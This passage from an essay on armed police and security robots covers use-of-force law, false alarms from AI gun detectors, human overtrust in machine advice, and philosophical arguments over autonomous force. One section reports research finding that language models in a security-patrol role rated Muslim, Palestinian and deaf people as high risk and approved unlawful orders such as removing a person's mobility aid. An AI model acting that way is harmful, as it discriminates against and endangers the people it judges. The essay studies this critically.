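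The difference is smaller if somebody else is at risk. A man who shoots at the robot may be firing through a thin wall into a neighbour's home. In Case C, the gunman in the school threatens the pupils wherever the drone's pilot is, so the pilot's safety makes almost no difference to whether force is reasonable.

The Supreme Court has not decided how much more patience courts should expect from a remote operator. The better reading of *Graham* is probably that the allowance for split-second decisions depends on the pressure the officer was actually under. *Barnes* supports this reading, because the distance between the officer and the suspect is among the circumstances a court must now consider. A judge could still follow *Graham* by treating the operator as the officer on the scene, with the usual allowance.

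### Distance, time and fewer shootings

Police who support armed robots make the same point about distance but draw a different conclusion. They argue that an officer who isn't afraid will make better decisions and shoot less often. A robot lets her hold fire when the situation is ambiguous and gives negotiators more time. It also gives her more weapons to choose from. An officer facing an armed man often can't get close enough to use a Taser, but a robot can.

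Some evidence suggests that distance helps. Isaacs and colleagues describe a call in Chula Vista, California, about a man waving a gun. A police drone arrived before the officers, and its operator saw that the gun was a cigarette lighter and told them. In 2016, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to take a gun away from a barricaded suspect. Neither robot was armed, though, so these cases are better evidence for sending robots than for giving them weapons.

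The claim that armed robots would reduce shootings assumes that officers would use a robot's Taser in place of a gun. When Chicago gave Tasers to its patrol officers in 2010, Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found that Taser use rose sharply and fewer officers were injured, but they found no evidence that police fired their guns less. A robot might do better than a hand-held Taser because it extends the officer's reach and removes her fear. But police could also use it on people they would otherwise have left alone or persuaded to cooperate.

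The Policing Project warns about using force through a screen, and Isaacs and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a military drone pilot who compared his work to a video game. They add that members of a team watching a screen may share responsibility to the point that none of them feels it, or the team may be calmer than one officer alone, and that researchers need to study which happens.

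They lean towards never arming police robots. For cities that do, they propose four rules:

- Operators should have strong duties to calm the situation, because they are not in danger.
- Police might use robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with something less lethal.
- The weapon should stay locked until a supervisor has approved its use.
- Independent reviewers should examine every use and publish the results.

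The arguments about distance and time support a remote-controlled robot much better than an autonomous one. An officer steering the robot from the street is just as safe as she would be if it decided alone. If the robot gives her more time, she can use it to make the decision herself. Autonomy would help mainly when she had no time to decide, or when the radio link failed as the robot entered a building. In those situations, gunfire may be seconds away and a mistake would probably be fatal. Isaacs and colleagues call lethal autonomous weapons in policing a "non-starter".

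### Was the Dallas killing lawful?

In 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to charge the officers who used an explosive on a robot's arm to kill Micah Johnson. No court seems to have ruled on whether the killing was constitutional.

The police have a strong case under American law. Each factor in *Graham* counted against Johnson. He had murdered five officers, was armed and threatening to kill more people, and was refusing arrest. He had also exchanged fire with police during the standoff and claimed to have planted bombs, and negotiation had failed. The unusual weapon may not matter much. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a deputy had rammed a fleeing car and left its driver paralysed. The Supreme Court said that there is no special test for deadly force and that all that matters is whether the force was reasonable. If a police marksman could lawfully have shot Johnson through a window,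 it is hard to see why an explosive that killed only him would be unconstitutional.

The case against using the robot depends on whether the threat was immediate. Johnson was cornered, with no hostages, and the people he could most easily shoot were the officers in the corridor. Critics argue that the officers could have pulled back and waited, or sent the robot in with tear gas. Police Chief David Brown claimed that the alternatives were too dangerous. This is a good argument against storming the room but a weaker one against waiting, unless the officers guarding the exits were also in danger, as they may well have been.

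Police also can't stop or limit an explosion after setting it off, whereas an officer with a rifle can lower it if the man drops his gun, and one bullet may wound without killing. An explosive may also hurt people nearby. In 1985 Philadelphia police dropped explosives from a helicopter onto a house occupied by the radical group MOVE. The resulting fire killed eleven people, five of them children, and in 1996 a federal jury found that the city had used excessive force. The Dallas police had a much better case for using one because Johnson was alone.

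An American court would probably have found the killing lawful. Even a judge who doubted that might have dismissed a claim against the officers under qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued for damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. Courts often require an earlier case with very similar facts, and in 2016 there was none. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. He lost, although an earlier case had established that police may not release a dog on someone who is lying down.

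Under the 1990 UN principles the answer is less certain. The police meant to kill Johnson, so they needed to show that killing him was strictly unavoidable to protect life. They could probably show this if he was able to fire at any moment on officers or people leaving the building, but not if he was trapped where he could hurt nobody who stayed out of the corridor. The robot was attractive because it let police act from a distance, but that distance also made it harder to argue that they had run out of alternatives.

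### A robot with nobody at the controls

An officer decided to kill Johnson, so a court could have asked what the officer knew. If a robot had made that decision, there would have been no officer on the scene in the sense *Graham* requires, and no human belief to assess.

*Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) offers a way round this. Police chasing a stolen car blocked the road with an unlit lorry behind a bend, and the driver died when he hit it. The Supreme Court held that police seize a person if he is stopped by the thing they put in place to stop him, even though nobody did anything to him at the moment of the crash. By the same reasoning, police who switch on an armed robot would be responsible under the Fourth Amendment for seizing whomever it stops. The Court added that a seizure can be unconstitutional even when police detain the wrong person, provided that they meant to detain somebody.

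A court would then have to decide whether the seizure was reasonable. It might treat the robot's sensor readings as if an officer had seen them, and ask whether a reasonable officer would have fired. This would let a police department rely on a belief that no human held. The court could instead judge the person who switched the robot on by what she knew about the robot and the place. That fits *Brower* better, since the question there was whether police had been reasonable in setting up the roadblock as they did.

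*Barnes* matters more for an autonomous robot than for an officer. The rule that the Court rejected would have limited a judge to the last few seconds, when no human was making decisions. A judge may now also consider the earlier human decisions to buy the robot, set its target profile and send it into a building. But the Court left open whether police should be held responsible for creating the danger themselves, so a department could still argue that the robot's last sensor reading justified the shot, however careless the earlier decisions were.

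The warning requirement in *Garner* and the allowance for split-second decisions in *Graham* would both count against the department, because a robot can shout a warning at no risk to itself and the person who chose to deploy it may have had weeks to think. To judge whether that choice was reasonable, a court would need evidence of how often the robot mistakes a harmless person for a dangerous one.

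## Can a machine tell who is a threat?

Most of the evidence comes from cameras that look for guns in American schools, where software raises an alarm and people decide how to respond. These systems do find guns, but gunmen are so rare that nearly every alarm is about someone harmless. A weapon that acted directly on the alarms would nearly always hurt the wrong person.

### A snack bag in Baltimore County

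Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches security camera footage for objects shaped like firearms. At 7.04 p.m. on 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old waiting outside Kenwood High School in Maryland for a lift home after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. According to a lawsuit that he and three friends filed in November 2026, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent (Matthews, in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026)).

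Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and passed it on. By 7.06, two school safety officials and a police representative had decided that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. Under the rules described by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), that should have ended the matter, because other staff receive alerts only for information. But the principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture of Allen's hand. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education found that zooming in could hide the cancellation message. At 7.17 the principal told the school's police officer, who called the local station, and the first patrol car arrived at 7.23.

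According to the lawsuit, eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn, then made all four kneel and handcuffed and searched them. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, which "would have been a real problem" (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). No court has tested these allegations, though the schools and police have accepted that their procedures needed improving.

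The software was wrong, and so were the first people who checked it. The second group of reviewers got it right within two minutes, but their answer never reached the officers. An autonomous weapon would have acted at 7.04. So would a supervised weapon that acted unless its operator vetoed it within five seconds, since even the reviewers who got it right needed longer.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the alert, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and ignores race and gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. Software that ignores race can still produce unequal results. It could, for example, make more mistakes about dark hands in poor light, and only a comparison of false alarms between groups would reveal that. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys, which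 concerns the principal's judgement rather than the software.

### How often the alarms are wrong

A weapon detector can raise an alarm about something harmless or miss a real weapon. Its maker can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a claim that it catches 99 per cent of guns means little without its false-alarm rate.

The best figures from a working system come from Baltimore County. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring stage filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same flags, fewer than 1 flag in 2,500 required notifying the police.

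In their lawsuit, the students describe this as a false-positive rate above 99 per cent. That is too simple, because some alerts were for replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. This distinction matters for judging the software, but much less for deciding whether to arm it. ZeroEyes, a competitor, boasts in a 2026 press release that its system alerted a California school to a pupil with a plastic water gun. Even if the detector worked perfectly, the situation called for no more than a word from a teacher.

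Missed weapons are harder to count. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old killed a fellow pupil and then himself. Omnilert's software was running, but none of the cameras connected to it had a view of the pistol. In Utica, New York, a pupil carried a hunting knife past Evolv's entrance scanners and later stabbed a classmate. The Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of deceptive advertising, and a 2024 settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims. Evolv's scanners have also found weapons, including a loaded gun in a pupil's backpack.

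No independent body seems to have published both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for a camera system in working schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms perform well scientifically but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

### A very good detector, and almost no gunmen

Suppose that a school uses a detector much better than any that has been independently shown to exist. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical:

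- The school makes 200,000 screenings a year.
- The detector wrongly flags 1 harmless person in 10,000.
- It catches 99 per cent of attackers.
- A real attacker comes once in 100 school-years.

The detector raises 200,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20 false alarms a year and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 true ones, or roughly one true alarm a century. If a human reviewer rejects 95 per cent of the false alarms and none of the true ones, one false alarm a year remains.

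| Per school, per year (hypothetical) | Detector alone | Detector and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 20 | 1 |
| True alarms | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| False alarms for each true one | about 2,000 | about 100 |

If the detector controlled an unsupervised pepper-spray turret, the school would spray about 2,000 harmless people for each attacker. With the reviewer, it would spray about 100. Without a reviewer, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 20 million screenings if false alarms were to be as rare as true ones.

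Real systems do worse than the example. In 2024, New York police tried Evolv's scanners in the subway and reported 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, more than 400 times the example's rate. The scanners found twelve knives and no guns. The Baltimore Banner reports that Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023. Even if there were only 2,000 over two years, each of the county's 165 schools would have averaged about six a year, after the company had already filtered them.

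False alarms are tolerable when the response is a second look, but not when it is force. A chance of stopping a shooting justifies twenty unnecessary looks a year. The Kenwood case falls between the two, because officers who arrive expecting a gunman may shoot somebody who reaches into his pocket.

The calculation applies to a machine that watches everyone all the time, and much less to a robot that police send to a place where somebody is already shooting. If one of 50 people in a corridor is the gunman, the same detector would have a 99 per cent chance of flagging him and about a 1 in 200 chance of wrongly flagging any of the other 49. That favours the school drone in Case C over an always-on sentry, since the drone flies only after a person raises the alarm. But the 1-in-200 figure assumes that none of the other 49 is holding a gun, and in a Florida school one of them may be an armed guardian.

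### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A real reviewer would probably do worse than the one in the example. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook, Daniel Holman and colleagues, tested how people respond to a machine's advice. Volunteers played a drone-warfare game with twelve rounds. In each round, they saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the player had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its answer, the player chose again, and then the player decided whether to fire a missile.

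The robot's opinions were random, although the players did not know this. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. It made little difference whether the robot was a life-sized humanoid in the room or a box on a screen.

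The participants were lay people doing an artificial memory task with blurry evidence, and they weren't told between rounds whether they had been right. A trained officer looking at a clear live picture would probably do better. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice. But their participants had already chosen an answer before the robot gave its advice, so this may not be enough when the evidence is poor.

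*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers in military ethics, seems to suggest the opposite. Its participants often doubted the machine's moral understanding, and none reported following its advice blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The two results are compatible if people defer to a machine about what is in a picture but resist its moral advice. That would be bad for supervised force, because the guard at her screen might think hard about whether to spray a burglar but accept without question that the man is one. Another possible explanation is that participants in the field study followed the advice more than they admitted.

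The rarity of real guns may also make reviewers more likely to miss them. In the example, a reviewer would see about twenty false alarms a year and probably no true alarm in her whole career. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when 1 picture in 100 did. A reviewer used to false alarms may dismiss a real gun as well, so the example is generous in assuming that she passes every true alarm.

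A supervisor therefore needs time, a good picture and some way of staying in practice. Baltimore County's safety staff show that people can do the job, though they had a minute or two and no weapon fired while they were looking.

### Language models on patrol

A gun detector recognises objects, but language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also take in a description or picture of a person and choose what a robot should do, so people can ask them directly who is dangerous.

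*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested two models in the role of a security patrol officer who judges people as low, medium or high risk. The researchers described each person only by a label, such as "a Muslim person" or "a deaf person", and measured the probability that each model gave to the word "high". The label doesn't indicate what the person is doing, so an unbiased model would give every label the same result.

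The smaller model, Mistral 7B, gave "high" a probability of at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people. The probability was 0.5 or more for Black, Roma and Jewish people, trans women, deaf people and people with ADHD, while British, Japanese and European people had the lowest probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave a probability near zero for almost everyone, but about 0.5 for Iraqis. The result for deaf people is especially worrying in a guard robot, because a deaf person also will not respond to a spoken warning.

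Both models are several generations old, and developers have since worked hard to reduce this kind of bias, so their results are poor evidence about a robot built in 2026. The results still show that a model can look almost perfectly fair on most groups and fail badly on one, which a test of only a few groups would miss. Image models have had similar problems. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) cites a 2021 finding by Steed and Caliskan that one such model associated minority racial groups with weapons. Nobody seems to have published a test that changes only a person's clothes, although a hood or a workman's tool belt could affect the result.

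Azeem and colleagues also found that the models they tested would approve dangerous or unlawful instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid. So even a model that judged strangers fairly could be dangerous if the wrong person gave it orders.

More recently, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, wrote 75 questions from Korean police manuals and put them to versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. Police experts and an AI grader found that the answers fell well short of the manuals, particularly on facts. The models had no access to the manuals, which a police force would presumably supply. Only 13 of the questions dealt with the first response to an incident, and all of them called for written answers, so the test did not measure whether a model can tell a frightened man from an angry one.

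### Correctly identified, and still not a threat

Even a perfect gun detector would show only that somebody is holding a gun. In June 2021, a gunman in Arvada, Colorado, killed a police officer. Johnny Hurley, a passer-by with a pistol, shot the gunman and then picked up his rifle. Another officer arrived, saw Hurley holding it and killed him. A machine in that officer's place would have recognised the rifle but mistaken Hurley for a threat, unless it had seen what happened a minute earlier.

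Surrender can also look like a threat. A man who wants to give up a pistol tucked into his waistband has to take hold of it first. Another man may point an empty gun because he wants the police to shoot him, and a camera cannot show whether the magazine is empty. Software that follows a whole sequence of movements could resolve some of these cases, and a microphone would help with others, but the man may not yet have decided what he will do next.

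Police officers make all these mistakes too. A 2015 review of the Philadelphia police for the US Justice Department found that about 15 per cent of the people officers had shot at were unarmed. In about half of those cases, or about 7 per cent of shootings, the officer had mistaken a harmless object or movement for a weapon, much as the software did at Kenwood. That figure is not directly comparable with a detector's error rate, because it leaves out the far more numerous encounters in which officers saw no threat and did nothing.

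Laboratory work suggests that training helps people judge threats. In 2007, Joshua Correll and colleagues had police officers and members of the public decide quickly whether to shoot Black and white men pictured holding guns or harmless objects. Both groups were slower to respond to armed white men and unarmed Black men. But the officers were more accurate, and their final decisions, unlike the public's, showed no racial bias. An armed robot would have to be more accurate than trained officers like these for accuracy to justify its use.

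### The machine that can wait

A supporter of armed robots could accept all these error rates and reply that a robot does not have to act on a first impression. In 2014, a Cleveland officer shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a toy gun, about two seconds after the patrol car pulled up. A robot has no life of its own to protect, so it could have waited for the boy to put the toy down. If he had been a real gunman, it could have waited until he aimed at somebody. It would then have acted on what it saw him do, whereas the officer had to guess.

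This is a good argument, and it changes the numbers. Suppose waiting cleared up 999 of every 1,000 false alarms without letting any attacker go. The hypothetical school's 20 false alarms a year would fall to one every fifty years, so the machine would hurt about two harmless people for each attacker. That ratio is still bad for a gun, but arguably not for a short burst of pepper spray.

A robot can wait before firing because it has no life to lose, but the delay may put other people in great danger. The Nashville gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds. A machine in that cafeteria that waited until he had clearly begun shooting would have let him fire at least once into a room full of pupils. Waiting carries little risk in an empty warehouse, or in a siege where the police have cleared the street, and there a human usually has time to look as well. In a crowded room waiting is dangerous, and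 a machine that fires early to avoid that danger is again relying on its initial assessment.

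## Is it wrong for a machine to use force even when it judges correctly?

Suppose an armed machine used force only on people who really were about to hurt somebody. Some philosophers think it would still be wrong to let the machine act alone, while others think it would be wrong to hold it back. Most of them had soldiers in mind, but their arguments also apply to police robots and armed home-security devices.

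A machine can judge correctly in the relevant sense without being perfect. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, imagines experts who compare the results of human and machine targeting and try to tell which is which. If the machine consistently does at least as well as people, he counts its targeting as proper. For some people the moral enquiry ends there. But Heyns thinks a machine should not have the power of life and death, even if it can use that power properly and would save many lives.

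### The case for letting the machine act

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could fight more lawfully than people. Stretched to cover police and householders, his case is roughly this:

1. People often break the rules on force because they are frightened, tired or angry.
2. A machine has no such feelings and does not need to protect itself.
3. So a machine could come to follow the rules better than people do.
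4. If two ways of using force would stop the same attackers, we should choose the one that harms fewer other people.
5. Therefore, once a machine follows the rules better than people, we may use it, and perhaps we should.

Heyns concedes the first premise, calling human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low". In *No Right To Mercy* (2020), the philosopher Maciej Zając strengthens the second. He argues that a robot's survival has no value in itself, so it could take risks to capture someone whom a soldier would shoot.

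*Crimes of Dispassion*, a paper on systematic killing, objects that arguments for autonomous weapons too often rest on an abstract and overly idealised picture. It also warns that official approval and routine erode moral restraint in the people who use weapons, and that autonomous weapons would amplify both. If police machines could use force without a human decision, the police might stop noticing how often it happened.

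In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2018) argues that better sensors could just as well inform a human commander. They could also inform police who steer a robot from a safe place, so Arkin's case is strongest when an operator would have only seconds to look.

### Must a person be judged by a person?

ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns as calling the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Taken literally, that would condemn the remote-controlled robot in Dallas. But in his 2017 article Heyns accepts weapons over which people keep meaningful control, so his real objection is to a machine that chooses. His argument, with some help from Human Rights Watch, runs like this:

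1. Every person has a worth that does not depend on his usefulness or his conduct.
2. Whoever kills a person must take that worth into account, which means grasping what a life is and what its loss means.
3. A machine cannot grasp this. It treats the person as an object that fits a description.
4. Therefore a machine that kills a person violates his dignity, even if a human would have been right to kill him.

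Heyns adds that the victim has no humanity to appeal to. The citizens in whose name the machine kills lose the chance to make a moral decision.

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, starts from a duty:

1. The rights to life and to due process give way only under limited conditions.
2. Before anyone uses lethal force, somebody must determine that those conditions hold in the particular case.
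3. That means weighing the evidence, considering other ways to read it and reaching an informed opinion, which no automated process can do.
4. Therefore nobody may give a machine the authority to start lethal force without a human determination each time.

Asaro applies this argument to policing, border control, prisons and private security as well as war. Heyns argues that the victim is wronged, whereas Asaro argues that the person who switches on the machine breaks a duty. Asaro's argument could therefore hold even if the victim lost nothing by having a machine judge him.

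The sceptics mostly criticise the idea of dignity. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that dignity is an essentially open concept, which is why fierce opponents can all endorse it. He thinks critics of autonomous weapons inflate the concept, and that once we have judged an act wrong, adding that it offends against dignity gives no further reason to condemn it. Sharkey reports that he ties dignity to a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. Autonomous weapons could violate some of these rights, chiefly by filling civilians with dread, but so could remote-controlled missiles.

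Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons and agrees that they compromise dignity, but she doesn't think this is the most compelling objection, because other weapons also compromise dignity and there is no agreed definition of it. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that opponents need to identify a property that all these weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always conflicts with dignity, and that they have struggled to agree on one. Lim (2019) adds in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity assumes what needs to be proved.

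One candidate for the missing property, from Haiden's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (2025), is that the machine is not conscious. This fits fairly well, since neither an advanced drone nor a spring gun is conscious. But it doesn't explain why a person who may rightly be stopped has a claim to be stopped by a conscious being.

### What does the victim lose?

A police turret with a switch for manual and automatic fire might shoot a gunman whom any officer would also have shot. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) observes that only the operator of such an optionally autonomous weapon could know whether it had violated the victim's dignity. People can be wronged without knowing it, as the victims of a peeping Tom are. But those victims clearly lose their privacy, and supporters of Heyns's dignity objection still have to explain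 what the gunman lost.

Zając thinks the gunman lost nothing, or at least that a soldier in his place would have lost nothing. Someone under attack responds to a threat, and hardly any soldier has thought about the value of his enemy's life before firing. Zając argues that the enemy has a right to be treated in a certain way, but no right to be thought of in a certain way. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* even suggests that dignity might favour precise machines if they spared people a slow and degrading death.

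Zając accepts one loss as real, the chance of mercy. His example is from the American Civil War, when General Grant could have turned his artillery on a crowded bridge as the Confederates fled Richmond, but "had not the heart". Grant's men then had to fight the soldiers he had spared. Zając concludes that low-ranking soldiers who spare a dangerous enemy probably do more harm than good on average, at least when their side's cause is just, so the loss of mercy cannot justify a worldwide ban.

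Mercy is usually less risky in civilian life than in war. A householder who lets a frightened burglar run off with the television puts no comrades at risk. Much of what would be mercy in war is also a legal duty for police, who may not shoot a man who has stopped being dangerous. A machine that judged correctly would have to spare him too, but it would lack the freedom to spare someone the rules still allowed it to hurt.

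### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two arguments. They claimed first that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, which is a reason to doubt that a machine would judge correctly at all. Their other argument grants that it might:

1. There is something wrong with killing a person, even a legitimate target, unless the killer acts for the right reasons.
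2. A machine does not act for reasons. It produces the response that its program determines.
3. Therefore there is something wrong with every killing by an autonomous weapon, even a flawless one.

Their evidence for the first premise is that we would object to sending a known sociopath into combat, even if we were sure he would obey every rule. A civilian equivalent is a police marksman who joined because he enjoys killing and waits for lawful chances to do it. Most people would want him off the force, even if every shot he fired was justified.

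Zając answers that we distrust the sociopath because nobody could be sure of him. If we could, he says, we would tell him to feel differently about defending his country, not to stop doing it. We would be objecting to his character, and a machine has no inner life to object to. A simple machine might also carry out the good intentions of the person who programmed it. This second reply works better for a general aim, such as protecting pupils, than for a decision about the boy in the corridor, whom the programmer never considered.

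Criminal law gives Purves and his colleagues a little support. In 1850 an English court upheld the conviction of a constable called Dadson, who had shot a fleeing wood thief in the leg. The law then allowed an officer to shoot an escaping felon, and the thief's criminal record made him a felon, but Dadson did not know about the record. The fact that would have justified the shooting was therefore not his reason for it. The American rule on spring guns, by contrast, depends only on whether the intruder was in fact dangerous.

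Better machines might weaken the second premise, since today's AI agents produce reasons and sometimes act in line with them, though it is harder to tell whether they act *for* those reasons. Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that a robot without empathy and similar capacities may be unfit to make moral decisions, while a robot that had them might have moral standing, so that we could wrong it by ordering it to kill.

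Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think other considerations can outweigh their objection, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

### When nobody can fairly take the blame

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, published the best-known argument from responsibility in 2007:

1. It is wrong to use lethal force unless somebody can fairly answer for wrongful deaths.
2. The programmer and the commander cannot fairly answer for a choice that they neither made nor could predict.
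3. Nobody can hold the machine to account, because nothing we do to it would count as punishment.
4. Therefore it is wrong to use a weapon that chooses its own targets.

A machine that never made a mistake would kill no one wrongly, but every real machine will make some mistakes, even if it makes fewer than people do. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes building robots that interpret human blame and respond to it. This might improve a robot's conduct, but it is hard to imagine a victim's family accepting it as justice.

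Sparrow's first premise may be too strong. An officer who makes a reasonable mistake about a toy gun may deserve no blame, yet few people conclude that police must never carry guns. A supporter of Sparrow can reply that the officer at least has to explain herself, but perhaps a chief who deployed the robot knowing its error rate could explain that decision too. The responsibility gap raises further problems in law, but Sparrow's moral argument depends on whether anyone can fairly volunteer to answer for the machine.

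### Whose defence is it?

In war, soldiers on both sides may attack each other. Birnbacher calls them "part of the game", so he considers only threats to civilians' dignity. Zając criticises him for leaving soldiers out, but also draws on war when he says that hardly any modern combatants have a personal relationship with the enemy they kill. Sparrow argues in *Robots and respect* that respect for an enemy requires such a relationship. He admits that the theory behind calling autonomous weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still thinks it strong enough to support a ban.

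Zając's reply is weaker in a police siege, where an officer may have talked to the man for six hours and know his children's names. Replacing her with a machine would remove a real relationship. Sceptics therefore have a harder time rebutting the dignity argument in policing than in war.

Force in civilian life also needs a different justification from force in war, because nobody may be targeted simply for being a combatant. On a common view, a person may hurt an attacker because she has a right not to be harmed, and an attacker who wrongly threatens her loses his own right against the force that is necessary and proportionate to stop him. A robot has no such right. A drunk who kicks a patrol robot damages somebody's property, but the robot may not spray him in self-defence.

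A machine's use of force has to be justified as the defence of other people. That is a respectable justification, since a passer-by may defend a stranger. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, argued in 1991 that the permission comes from the victim's right and the attacker's threat, and does not depend on the defender's intentions. If she is right, it is hard to see how an attacker could complain about being stopped by a machine. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would have to reject her view, at least in part.

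Other philosophers, notably Jeff McMahan, think an attacker loses his claim not to be harmed only if he is morally responsible for the threat. On that view, to judge correctly, a machine that sees a man about to shoot would also have to allow for the possibility that he is delirious or being forced to do it. Most people would still let a defender stop such a man, but might expect her to accept more risk before hurting him.

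A machine can accept any amount of risk to itself, so it can use milder means than a human defender. A robot could stand in a bedroom doorway and let an intruder hit it with a crowbar until the police came. If blocking the door would protect the family, spraying the intruder is unnecessary, even though a parent without a robot might have had to use a kitchen knife.

### Can a person choose a machine as a bodyguard?

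Suppose a woman's violent former husband has broken into her home before. She lives an hour from the nearest police station and is too ill to fight. If anyone may set up a machine to defend themselves, she may.

Her consent settles some moral questions. She can accept the risk that the sentry will mistake her for her husband in the dark, and she can choose a machine over a hired guard in her hallway. But she cannot consent for a visiting sister, and she certainly can't waive the claims of a neighbour or her husband. The husband forfeits his claim against necessary force if he has come to kill her, but not if he has come drunk to post a letter.

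She may also not need an autonomous weapon, because the sentry could wake her, show her the hallway and wait for her to press a button. She would then judge him herself, and the machine would only aim. The moral question remains for the few seconds when she is asleep or cannot reach the button, but not when she is away from home, because the sentry then has nobody to defend.

Asaro would refuse her an autonomous weapon that might kill, because the duty he argues for binds individuals as well as states. That is a lot to ask of her if the alternative is her death, but much less if she could trigger the weapon herself with a button.

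### Killing, hurting and holding

The duty Asaro describes concerns lethal force, but he suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated arrest, detention and restriction of movement, and even to eviction and the denial of healthcare. If the objection applied to every automated restriction of movement, it would forbid even ticket barriers. Heyns uses "autonomous weapons" without the word "lethal" so that the term covers less-lethal weapons in policing. Sharkey quotes Heyns as wanting meaningful human control to guide the use of AI in general.

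Some of these arguments extend more naturally from killing to injury than others. Heyns's premise about grasping the value of a life fits killing best, though a machine understands pain no better than it understands death. The argument of Purves and his colleagues extends to injury fairly easily, because a police officer who pepper-sprays people for pleasure acts for the wrong reasons, just as a murderous marksman does. Sparrow's argument applies wherever a mistake is serious enough that somebody must answer for it.

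One plausible limit is to allow machines to use only force that a human can correct before most of the harm is done. If a warehouse door wrongly locks a cleaner in, a guard can look at the camera and let him out. By the time anyone reviews a burst of pepper spray, the person has already suffered the pain, and after a shooting a review can only settle blame. This favours letting machines block people and briefly hold them, but not hurt or kill them, though killing is the more serious wrong.

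Restraint can kill. A robot that pins a man face down can suffocate him, and a door that stays locked in a fire can kill everyone behind it. The safest rule would therefore allow machines to use only restraint that puts no pressure on the body and releases people when the power fails. A short lock-in would still violate someone's liberty if the machine made a mistake, but compensation comes much closer to repairing that than to repairing an injury.

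### The gunman and the empty control room

In Case C a pilot flies a drone at a gunman in a school. Suppose the radio link fails as the gunman reaches a full classroom, and the nearest officer is three minutes away. The drone's software has identified him correctly, and he is about to fire. If the drone waits for a human, pupils will die. None of the philosophers above seems to have discussed this case.

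Arkin's argument supports letting the drone act. There is no frightened officer to compare it with, and no remote operator to consult. Zając and Birnbacher would probably see no special objection either, since stopping the man does not humiliate him or use him for somebody else's ends. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could say that the drone's act is still wrong in some way, but that saving the pupils' lives outweighs this.

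Sparrow would ask who is responsible if the man with the gun is an armed member of staff. The school could name someone in advance, though that person might fairly object that she could not control a drone that had lost its link.

The duty Asaro describes has no exception for emergencies. It would cover a drone with a gun but might not cover one with pepper spray, because he is concerned with potentially lethal force. Heyns rejected full autonomy in war even where it could save many lives, and his general view of less-lethal weapons suggests he would have rejected the pepper-spray drone as well. He feared that if machines could decide to kill, it would be hard to say which decisions they should not make.

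That is a serious worry about society, but it would be hard to explain to the parents of a pupil who died while the drone hovered. She had a right to life too, and the gunman had no comparable claim to be left alone until a person could consider him. If the drone has judged correctly and carries only spray, refusing to let it act seems very hard to defend. Refusal is easier to understand if the drone carries a gun, yet an officer in the corridor could have shot the man without wronging him.

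Sharkey would object to the example's premise that the drone "has identified him correctly". She sees no good reason to expect that anyone can program or train a machine to understand what is morally acceptable, so for her that premise avoids the problem. Her objection is fair to raise against anyone who wants to turn the example into policy, because the school has to decide whether to arm the drone in August, when there is no gunman, and that decision also covers every false alarm for the rest of the year.

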